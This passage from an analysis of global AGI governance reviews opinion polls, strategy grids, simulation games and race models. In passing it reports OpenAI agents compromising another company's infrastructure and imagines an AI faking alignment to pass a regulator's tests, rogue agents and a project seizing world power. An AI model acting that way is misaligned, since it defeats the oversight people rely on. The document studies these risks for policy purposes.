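More recent expert surveys focus less on ideal institutions than on how governments are coping now. Most of the 350 experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, thought governance was failing. CFR reports that one of their main worries was regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

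The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, including retired generals and former White House officials, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that most expected AGI-like systems within a few years. Over half thought the risk of a catastrophe from loss of control was at or above the level they considered acceptable. The survey closed just before an OpenAI agent broke into another company's infrastructure, so the same people might be more worried now.

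These practitioners named speed and legal frameworks as the biggest obstacles to dealing with threats from AI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The survey report also concluded that the US government cannot verify what the leading laboratories claim. This counts against any design that relies on national regulators, including Belfield's inspectorate and Bostrom's open global investment. An international agency that checks national regulators can do little if those regulators cannot verify what companies tell them.

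### Would the public accept international control?

The best cross-country evidence comes from an experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", whether governments or technology firms developed them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

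Because the features varied independently, Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each affected people's choices. Aiming for safety raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by about 12 percentage points. Making it international and putting governments in charge each raised the chance by only about three points. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare.

That average is small, and preferences differed by country. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Almost every ambitious design needs the United States to take part, and a worldwide halt needs China as well.

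People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, but their views on national or international rules differed much less from other people's. A frightening accident might therefore increase demand for strict rules without increasing support for a treaty much. But this evidence is correlational, and opinion could change differently after a real disaster.

The experiment's proposals also left out the drawbacks of international regulation, including foreign inspectors, lost sovereignty and the risk that another country would cheat. American polls show less support when the question mentions such drawbacks. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that Forbes Tate Partners surveyed 2,036 people online for the organisation Fathom in January and February 2026. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, 83% supported slowing AGI development until people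 understood the risks better. But when asked to choose between international coordination on AGI and the United States keeping full control of its own path, only 49% chose coordination, while 41% chose full control. Support for coordination fell further when the question stated that it meant giving up some American control.

A Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 found an even closer split. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently, with a margin of error of three points. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans opposed it. A president of either party could probably find support for their own position, but a treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, which usually means votes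 from both parties.

Americans are more open to international bodies when asked whom they trust. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose another option, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a public-private one. Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some of those people may have distrusted everyone on the list.

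This wording is closer to a joint project than to an inspectorate, because it concerns who would run the AI. People who thought monitoring was more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership. Those who worried more about China leading in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. If rivalry with China gets worse, American voters may become less willing to support even a project shared with allies.

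### How popular is a pause?

Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternative. Data for Progress asked American voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain for Politico, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gave voters a series of choices, most of which presented each option with the strongest objection to it.

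| Poll | People asked | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely US voters | Support or oppose pausing advanced AI until a new regulator sets rules, and banning superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First, September 2026 | Adults in six countries | Pause because AI is already good enough, or continue for the benefits | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |
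| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% standards, 21% ban |

The last two rows are the most informative, because the same people preferred a ban to no regulation by 46 points and preferred standards to a ban by 45. A poll that offers only a pause or business as usual will make a halt look more popular than a poll that also offers a licensing scheme. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

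Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) found that nearly three quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers proved it safe. Respondents put international scientific organisations among their top choices to decide how development should proceed, ahead of AI companies. The institute is a campaign group and published the poll together with a call to prohibit superintelligence (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*), so it had an interest in the result.

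The Sanders and Casar bill would pause AI development only in the United States, and some supporters might change their minds if reminded that Chinese companies could catch up. When Public First asked about falling behind, majorities in several countries said it would be acceptable for their own country to lag if that meant a safer approach, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. But nearly half of those who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 said the United States must not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

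It is also unclear how much people care. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. That poll ended on 3 June, a few months before Quinnipiac's and before the industry's own calls for a slowdown in September. If AI has remained a low priority, politicians lose little by ignoring it. They would also have some freedom to agree on technical measures that few voters would notice, such as chip registers and inspections, but probably not on a halt that made familiar products worse or more expensive.

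## Scenario studies and simulation games

The Delphi panel rated governance models without agreeing on how soon AGI would arrive or how hard it would be to align. In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) vary those two conditions and work out which of three strategies they would prefer in each case. Their answers rest on argument because no one can test them by experiment. Role-played games add evidence about how people behave when they have to make such choices under pressure.

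### Three strategies under different conditions

Under cooperative development, several companies and countries build advanced AI within national and international rules, and use it to strengthen defences against attack. Belfield's inspectorate would fit this strategy. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a small alliance takes control of its AI companies and tries to win the race. Under a global moratorium, countries halt frontier development until they can resume it safely. Deterrence by sabotage is missing from the comparison, although it is meant to stop the kind of bid for dominance that strategic advantage involves.

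The timelines run until AI can fully replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically important task. This threshold is more demanding than Mollick's definition of AGI but less demanding than MacAskill's, which includes physical work. Alignment difficulty has ten levels. At levels 1–3, current training methods are enough. Levels 4–7 require experimental methods, such as probes that read a model's internal workings. At levels 8–10, alignment requires a fundamentally new approach or is impossible.

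The preferences of Martin and colleagues are roughly as follows:

| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (levels 1–3) | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if AI is only two or three years away | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate (levels 4–7) | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with stricter oversight, or strategic advantage around levels 5–6 | Cooperative development |
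| Very hard (levels 8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium, most clearly if AI is less than ten years away | Cooperative development |

Cooperative development is treated as the default because it has no single point of failure and is the easiest strategy to abandon. But it works only if responsible developers build defences, and the rest of society adopts them, before reckless developers catch up. If alignment is moderately difficult, an AI might also pass a regulator's tests by pretending to be aligned. Researchers might learn to detect this in twenty years, but probably not in three.

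Strategic advantage is meant for short timelines, when companies and countries would race anyway and dangerous abilities could spread before anyone was ready. A single project could keep those abilities from spreading and do as much alignment research as its leaders wanted. On a long timeline, the strategy starts an arms race early without securing a lead. If alignment is very hard, it makes no difference who wins, because nobody could control the resulting AI. Martin and colleagues call this a "suicide race", and it is their main reason for a moratorium. They would also want one if AI were only two or three years away, even if alignment were easy, because societies would have too little time to prepare for misuse and conflict.

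The right-hand column is less convincing. Martin and colleagues argue that with more than twenty years left, researchers might discover safer kinds of AI, and campaigners would waste political capital by demanding a halt too soon. But a treaty can take a decade to negotiate, and inspectors take even longer to gain real powers. If alignment looked very hard, governments would have good reason to start work on a halt long before they needed it.

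### Takeoff speed and the balance of attack and defence

The grid leaves out takeoff speed and the balance between attack and defence because Martin and colleagues expect both to follow from the other two conditions. They associate longer timelines with slower takeoffs, and shorter timelines or harder alignment with an advantage for attackers. An attacker can use a technology as soon as it works, but a defence protects everyone only after the whole society has adopted it.

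Strategic advantage works better in a fast takeoff, and cooperative development works better in a slow one. A fast takeoff is one of the best reasons for a moratorium, but governments are more likely to have time to negotiate one if takeoff is slow. If attackers have a large advantage over defenders, cooperative development may fail, because it assumes that many people will eventually have powerful AI. Strategic advantage could cope if the attackers' advantage is temporary, but a lasting one would favour a moratorium.

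However, long timelines do not guarantee a slow takeoff. If research stalled for twenty years while factories kept making better chips, a breakthrough could immediately run on an enormous stock of hardware. Martin and colleagues discuss this "hardware overhang" as a danger of lifting a moratorium, but it could arise without one. AGI could also be close while takeoff remains fairly slow. This combination may be more relevant now, and it would give cooperative development a better chance than the grid implies.

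### Counting feasibility and uncertainty

Martin and colleagues assume that all three strategies are feasible in principle and that the reader has no initial preference among them, though they admit that the second assumption is unrealistic. When they consider feasibility separately, they rank cooperative development first, strategic advantage second and a moratorium last. By late 2024, governments had created AI safety institutes and reporting rules. They were also investing in chip production and military AI, but none had nationalised a leading AI company. Proposals for a moratorium had attracted attention but led to little legislation.

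An invented example shows how much this could change the grid. If cooperative development has a 50% chance of adoption and a moratorium has a 5% chance, the moratorium must reduce risk ten times as much to match cooperative development's expected reduction. If alignment is moderately hard and cooperative development would remove 20% of the risk, a moratorium would have to remove 200%, which is impossible. But if alignment is so hard that cooperative development would remove only 2%, a moratorium that removed 60% would have the larger expected reduction, at 3% against 1%. On these numbers, a moratorium would still be the better option in the bottom row, but not in the contested cell above it.

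A weak moratorium could also be worse than none if it slowed only the most careful developers. Advocates answer that people exaggerate the difficulty. They argue that control over computing hardware can build on existing export controls, whereas strategic advantage requires winning a race without causing a war or creating a dictatorship.

Each cell describes what to do if you already know how hard alignment is and how much time is left. Uncertainty about these favours the moratorium. Suppose an effective halt would lose 5 units of value if alignment were easy and save 50 if it were very hard. The halt would be worthwhile if the chance of very hard alignment were above one in eleven (about 9%), so someone who thought alignment was probably easy could still want a halt.

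How easily governments could change course also matters. Governments that start with cooperative development can tighten the rules until they amount to a moratorium, or take over the companies later. Strategic advantage is much harder to leave, because an arms race destroys the trust that other strategies need. Governments might move from a moratorium to cooperative development, but Martin and colleagues consider a switch from a moratorium to strategic advantage infeasible. This is a good argument for starting with cooperation, provided there is enough time to switch.

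### Which cells fit December 2026?

The left-hand column seems the best fit. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 doesn't mean that AI will be able to do every remote job by then, and current models still fail many tasks that a competent employee could do. But if AI can soon do most AI research, the remaining gaps seem unlikely to last five years.

The row, alignment difficulty, is harder to choose. The OpenAI agents that compromised the company's research infrastructure in July are evidence against the easiest levels, but they don't show that alignment needs a fundamentally new approach. Moderate difficulty is therefore a reasonable central guess, though there is a substantial chance that alignment is harder. For the moderate-difficulty cell, Martin and colleagues recommend strategic advantage or a moratorium.

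Strategic advantage looks weaker than it did in 2024 because it requires the leader to be well ahead of everyone else, and in July Mollick estimated that Chinese models were only 6 to 12 months behind. A moratorium fits the cell better but is the least feasible of the three strategies. There is therefore a strong case for measures that cooperative development needs now and a moratorium would need later, such as chip registers, inspections and the legal power to stop a training run. Governments could begin these without first agreeing on how hard alignment is.

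*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also tries to avoid relying on one prediction of the future. It recommends that the United States prioritise measures that prevent strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or restrict AI progress. The strategy is sensible if the main danger is war or panic, but if alignment is very hard, it leaves the most dangerous projects running.

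People disagree about strategy partly because they place themselves in different cells, but they can also disagree when they face the same facts. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. Players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had passed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked the government for help.

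Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Their views also depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought was left. Better evidence about alignment would therefore settle only part of the disagreement, because governments would also need to know whether being first brings a lasting advantage.

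### Could the first project become a world government?

A fast takeoff would make strategic advantage more attractive but also make the winner harder to restrain. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it.

If alignment is achievable, someone has to decide which rules the AGI follows, settle unclear cases and approve changes. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and its successors. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm other countries without bloodshed. It could also prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. Everyone else would then have only as much power as the project chose to give them.

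This outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts and how much the project can do without outsiders. A project that still needed Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips would have to keep bargaining with their suppliers. The slower progress recorded at OpenAI in 2026 also makes a sudden leap less likely, but Forethought is right that nobody can yet rule one out.

A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can monitor it and take it over. A national project would be harder to stop, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment. An alliance that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder still, so a joint project might be the most likely of the three to become a world government. Forethought still prefers a joint project, because several governments could watch each other.

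The note illustrates this with a simple model in which each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic, and *n* leaders would have to cooperate to do it. The chance that they all want to is 0.2ⁿ, which is 20% for one leader and 0.16% for four. But this assumes the leaders are independent. If a war or economic crisis had even a 3% chance of turning all four towards autocracy together, the risk would be at least 3%, nearly 20 times higher. And *n* is 1 for any decision that one country can make alone, which in MacAskill's plan includes every ordinary decision of the United States.

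Forethought would limit the coalition to democracies. It argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one more. Counting this way makes excluding most of humanity look minor, and the people excluded would be unlikely to agree. A more practical argument comes from a survey of 24 countries, in which 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

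The coalition's rules would be temporary, so that people could design something better with the help of advanced AI. Each country's voting power would be fixed, since otherwise a country might gain votes by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. As in MacAskill's plan, countries outside the coalition would receive benefits and promises about their sovereignty, partly to discourage them from attacking the project.

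Forethought holds these conclusions weakly and does not claim they settle which design is best overall, since a government might, for example, handle alignment worse than a company would. But the argument counts against treating strategic advantage as a purely technical answer to short timelines, because the conditions that make that advantage easiest to win would also make the winner hardest to hold to account.

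### Written scenarios

Power could also become concentrated without a world government. RAND has sketched eight possible futures with AGI. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States while other countries trail behind. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens US rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale malfunction.

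The Millennium Project (2026) has published five scenarios for how AGI governance could develop by 2035. Its *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* describes them as ranging from failure to success. Each has a different author: the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, Bulgaria's AI representative to UNESCO Mariana Todorova, the futurists David Wood and José Cordeiro, and Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project.

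Five authors are likely to think of more possibilities than one, but their scenarios are harder to compare. If one scenario ends well and another badly, the difference could come from the governance model or from how optimistic each author is. Detailed scenarios are also unlikely to come true as written. A story with ten steps, each with an independent 80% chance of happening, has an 11% chance of happening in full. Such stories are more useful for finding problems that a governance model does not address than for estimating how well it would work.

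### Intelligence Rising

In a simulation game, players can depart from the author's story. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, which represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 games included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance.

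Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between AI projects, and it can keep some of these choices secret. All teams commit to their choices before the facilitator resolves the turn. If a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll helps decide whether that AI is safe.

No team delayed that deployment over imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Many of these players already knew about the risks, and when playing company leaders they often spent the early turns telling governments how important safety was. Near the end, they cut corners because they feared losing the race.

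Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, and each had to roll for safety. One unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. If three systems each had an independent 80% chance of being safe, all three would be safe only 51% of the time. Safety in a race therefore depends on both how many developers deploy dangerous systems and how careful each one is.

Teams agreed to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly in only a few games. Even then, at least one team with substantial AI research usually broke the agreement. Last-minute negotiations between the American and Chinese sides mostly failed. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI, as one would expect from Forethought's argument. The best results came when the teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and then signed an agreement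 with rigorous verification.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to think each side needs a guarantee that it can keep its own form of government, whoever builds the AI first. Otherwise the loser may see deployment as a threat to its existence. Nobody has yet shown how to make such a guarantee binding on a country with superintelligence. MacAskill's plan offers the same guarantee to countries in good standing, so it has the same problem.

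The games also suggest a danger in designs that use chips as leverage. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led the Chinese team to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories. Disrupting the chip supply usually slowed AI progress but didn't stop it, and it increased mistrust between the teams.

These results are better evidence of how things can go wrong than of how often they would. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. Most games took place in Europe or the United States, so the players may have known little about how Chinese leaders would behave. All five conference games were at events of the effective altruism community, which takes a strong interest in AI risk.

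The rules also shaped the results. When teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each one whether it would defect, and made defection easier if they had put little effort into verification. The finding that strong verification matters was therefore partly built into the game. Players could also gamble on the last turn without facing the consequences. In real life, OpenAI kept some of its training paused for two weeks after the July incident. This shows that a company can pause some training while it still has competitors, though doing so was much easier than giving up a lead just before superintelligence.

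### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND's exercises are shorter and focus on decisions in a crisis. Players need no preparation. By October 2025, according to Girven, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players took the roles of senior American officials and advised the president. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators trace it to uncontrolled AI agents that have spread around the world.

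*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later RAND exercise that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues brought the format to Germany, the Netherlands and France, where senior officials played cabinet members (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In Canada, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* drew on a separate full-day exercise with the government in spring 2025.

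| Exercise | Number of runs | Players |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Usually 8–12 per game, from students to AI company staff |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | The RAND format calls for 10–16 per session |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 in total, including 17 current or former US officials |
| AI-generated virus | 10 | 119 in total, including senior officials and experts |
| European exercises | 3 | 15–20 senior officials per session |

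In Robot Insurgency, whether players wanted to confront China or cooperate with it depended on who or what had caused the attack. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They saw little chance of mobilising against China and cooperating closely with it at the same time.

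A wrong accusation in the first week could therefore destroy the cooperation that governments needed in the second week. Deterrence by sabotage has the same problem, since a government that mistakes an AI accident for an attack may retaliate against the wrong target. Emergency procedures like those the World Internet Conference proposes would be most useful in such cases, but governments would have to agree on them before a crisis.

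Four runs cannot show how likely a US government would be to make that mistake, and the mix of players varied a lot between runs. Nine of the twelve players in one run were junior analysts, while all eleven in another were current or former officials. No team played the Chinese government, so the exercise could not test whether China would accept an American offer to cooperate. But Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to find gaps in preparation, and a few runs can be enough for that.

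The players identified precautions that would help no matter who was responsible. They wanted to protect critical infrastructure, isolate data centres that an attacker might have compromised, and have a plan for disabling dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI system within days. Many noted that most of the necessary expertise was in private companies, so officials would have to arrange access to it in advance.

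## Mathematical models of AI races and agreements

The players of Intelligence Rising cut corners on safety when they feared losing. Several mathematical models produce the same behaviour from a few assumptions, which makes it easier to see which assumption is responsible. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these models, so the models are much more useful for working out what would make a race or a treaty more dangerous than for predicting how dangerous it would be.

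### A race without an agreement

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

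A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The number *e* measures enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is small, a weak team can overtake almost any other by skipping precautions.

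Take two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. They are in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same *s* and each wins half the time. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it *ε*/2.

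Neither team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost, so

*s* = *µ*/(2*e*)

and the risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(2*e*), or zero if *µ* is at least 2*e*. With *n* teams, each would have won only one time in *n*, so it has less to lose by taking risks, and *s* falls to *µ*/(*ne*).

Teams that know only their own capability take more risks the weaker they are. If two teams know each other's capability, the leader's choice of safety level, *s*, depends on the gap between them, *Δ*. The weaker team can overtake only by setting its safety *Δ* below the leader's, which gives it an expected payoff of *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore raise *s* to *Δ*/*e* before overtaking becomes worthwhile, so when the gap is small, the leader chooses very little safety.

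The formulas give these risks of disaster when *µ* is 1.5:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams, and usually when there are fewer teams. This supports joint projects, which merge teams and give them a common interest. But more teams can be safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. If the importance of capability (*µ*) is 5 and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut back on safety and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

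The more surprising result is that a race is safest when the competitors don't know how far each has got. Inspectors who reported each side's progress without limiting what either could do next might therefore make a close race more dangerous, as might the spying that deterrence by sabotage depends on.

That result relies on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model, a country with a lead of *k* (in capability minus safety) wins with probability

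1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*))

where *m* is how decisive a lead is. If *k* is 0.1, the leader wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1 and 99% of the time when *m* is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting a corner buys a larger chance of victory. In their main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, open knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

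Openness helps when it reveals a wide gap, because the side that is behind stops trying to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the 1950s as an example of secrecy making a race worse. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Inspectors could have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik, however, revealed a narrow gap, and the United States sped up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to fit their model, so the cases illustrate the model but do not test it.

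AI may be moving from the first kind of race to the second. American and Chinese developers are closely matched, and automated research could make a small lead much more decisive. If so, governments should share information about capabilities early, or combine sharing with limits on what either side may do. Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest sharing technology with laggards to keep them out of the race, much like Belfield's bargain of chips in exchange for restraint. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

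Another result supports joint projects. If the loser of the race also runs dangerous tests, each side bears more of the risk from the other's carelessness and gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so both spend less on safety.

### Would either side want to stop?

Countries in these models can be more or less careful, but they cannot agree to stop racing. Whether such an agreement could last depends partly on what each country would do if it were sure the other had stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma it would race anyway, but in a trust dilemma it would stop too, and would race only out of fear that the other was racing.

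It is easy to make a model of an AI race produce a prisoner's dilemma, or avoid one, by choosing the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any country that slows down for safety then loses security, so both countries cut safety to the minimum. The formula leaves out the cost of a catastrophe, which nearly guarantees a prisoner's dilemma.

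Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two identical countries that weigh the advantage of being first against the perceived risk of hurrying. If the advantage is greater, both hurry. If the risk is greater, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of the countries will build AGI, so their model compares a careful race with a reckless one and cannot represent a lasting halt. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds shared risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

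Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence, that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, is also a reason to stop. If the advantage would be that large, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it finishes, losing control of the superintelligence would be disastrous, and whoever ran the project could overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries in a race should prefer mutual restraint.

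Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both countries stop and 1 each if both race. If only one races, the payoffs are 2 and 0. Their table gives the 2 to the country that stopped, which contradicts their text and looks like a slip. With the 2 given to the racer, and with *t* as the chance that the other country stops, stopping is better when

10*t* > 2*t* + (1 − *t*)

or when *t* is above one in nine, about 11%. Verification could then be quite poor and still be good enough. But this depends on the 10. If mutual restraint were worth 3, each country would need to be at least 50% confident in the other.

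Katzke and Futerman also describe how fear of a rival can lead a state to build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build it. Reliable inspection would help by lowering the 20%.

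How bad would losing control have to be for countries to stop out of self-interest? Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, derive a threshold. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, and loss of control is worth −*C*. Racing makes a country more likely to win but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it does. For two equally capable countries, a pause by both is stable if

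*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/*σ*)) × ½ − 1

where *σ* is uncertainty about the technology. When *W* is 1, so that defeat is worth nothing, and *σ* is 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6. Leaders who thought extinction even twice as far below defeat as defeat is below victory would keep to a mutual pause. For a country to pause while its rival races, *C* must be about 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the countries are in a trust dilemma.

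Sharing the benefits lowers the threshold. If the loser still got 30% of the value of winning, the threshold would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. This is a good argument for promises like MacAskill's to countries in good standing, if those countries believe them. Lower perceived danger raises the threshold. If racing carried a 5% risk, it would be 2.9.

The weak point of Roussel and colleagues' model is its definition of a pause. In the model, a country that pauses can still win the race, and the superintelligence it builds is certain to be safe. That describes slow, careful development in a world where enough care solves alignment. If development really halted, nobody would win, so a government that badly wanted superintelligence would value the halt less than the model implies.

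### When cheating pays

Suppose two countries have agreed to stop, but each would gain by racing in secret. Measure everything relative to keeping the agreement. A cheat gains *B* if nobody notices and loses *S* if the other side catches it, which happens with probability *d*. On average it gets (1 − *d*)*B* − *dS*. Keeping the agreement pays when this is zero or less, which means

*d* ≥ *B*/(*B* + *S*)

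The condition for deterring a race by sabotage has the same form, with sabotage as the penalty. The values below are illustrative.

| Situation | *B* | *S* | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff: a secret lead is modest and others can punish it | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Fast takeoff: a secret lead is worth far more | 20 | 3 | 87% |
| Fast takeoff with a much harsher penalty | 20 | 20 | 50% |
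| A winner that nobody can punish | Any positive value | 0 | 100% |

Takeoff speed affects both *B* and *S*. If AI improves slowly, a few months of secret work gives a cheat a somewhat better model, and the other countries can still cut off its chips or catch up. In a fast takeoff, the same few months might produce superintelligence. *B* would be enormous, and *S* may fall to zero, because sanctions have little effect on a country that can disarm everyone else. No inspectorate can guarantee detection, so an agreement has to stop a cheat before it reaches superintelligence.

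The condition also implies that the inspectors' job depends on whether *B* is negative or positive. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, *B* is negative, because a country would be worse off racing alone than if both stopped. Inspectors then only have to reassure each side that the other has stopped. If *B* is positive, they also have to deter cheating, which requires a much better inspectorate. Governments may not know whether *B* is positive or negative, since it depends on how the other side's leaders rate the danger.

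A joint project can raise *S* by giving each member equity and access that it would lose if it broke the agreement. Shared computing centres lower *B*, because a country with few chips of its own cannot make much progress in secret. Threats of sabotage also raise *S*, but only if the other side believes them.

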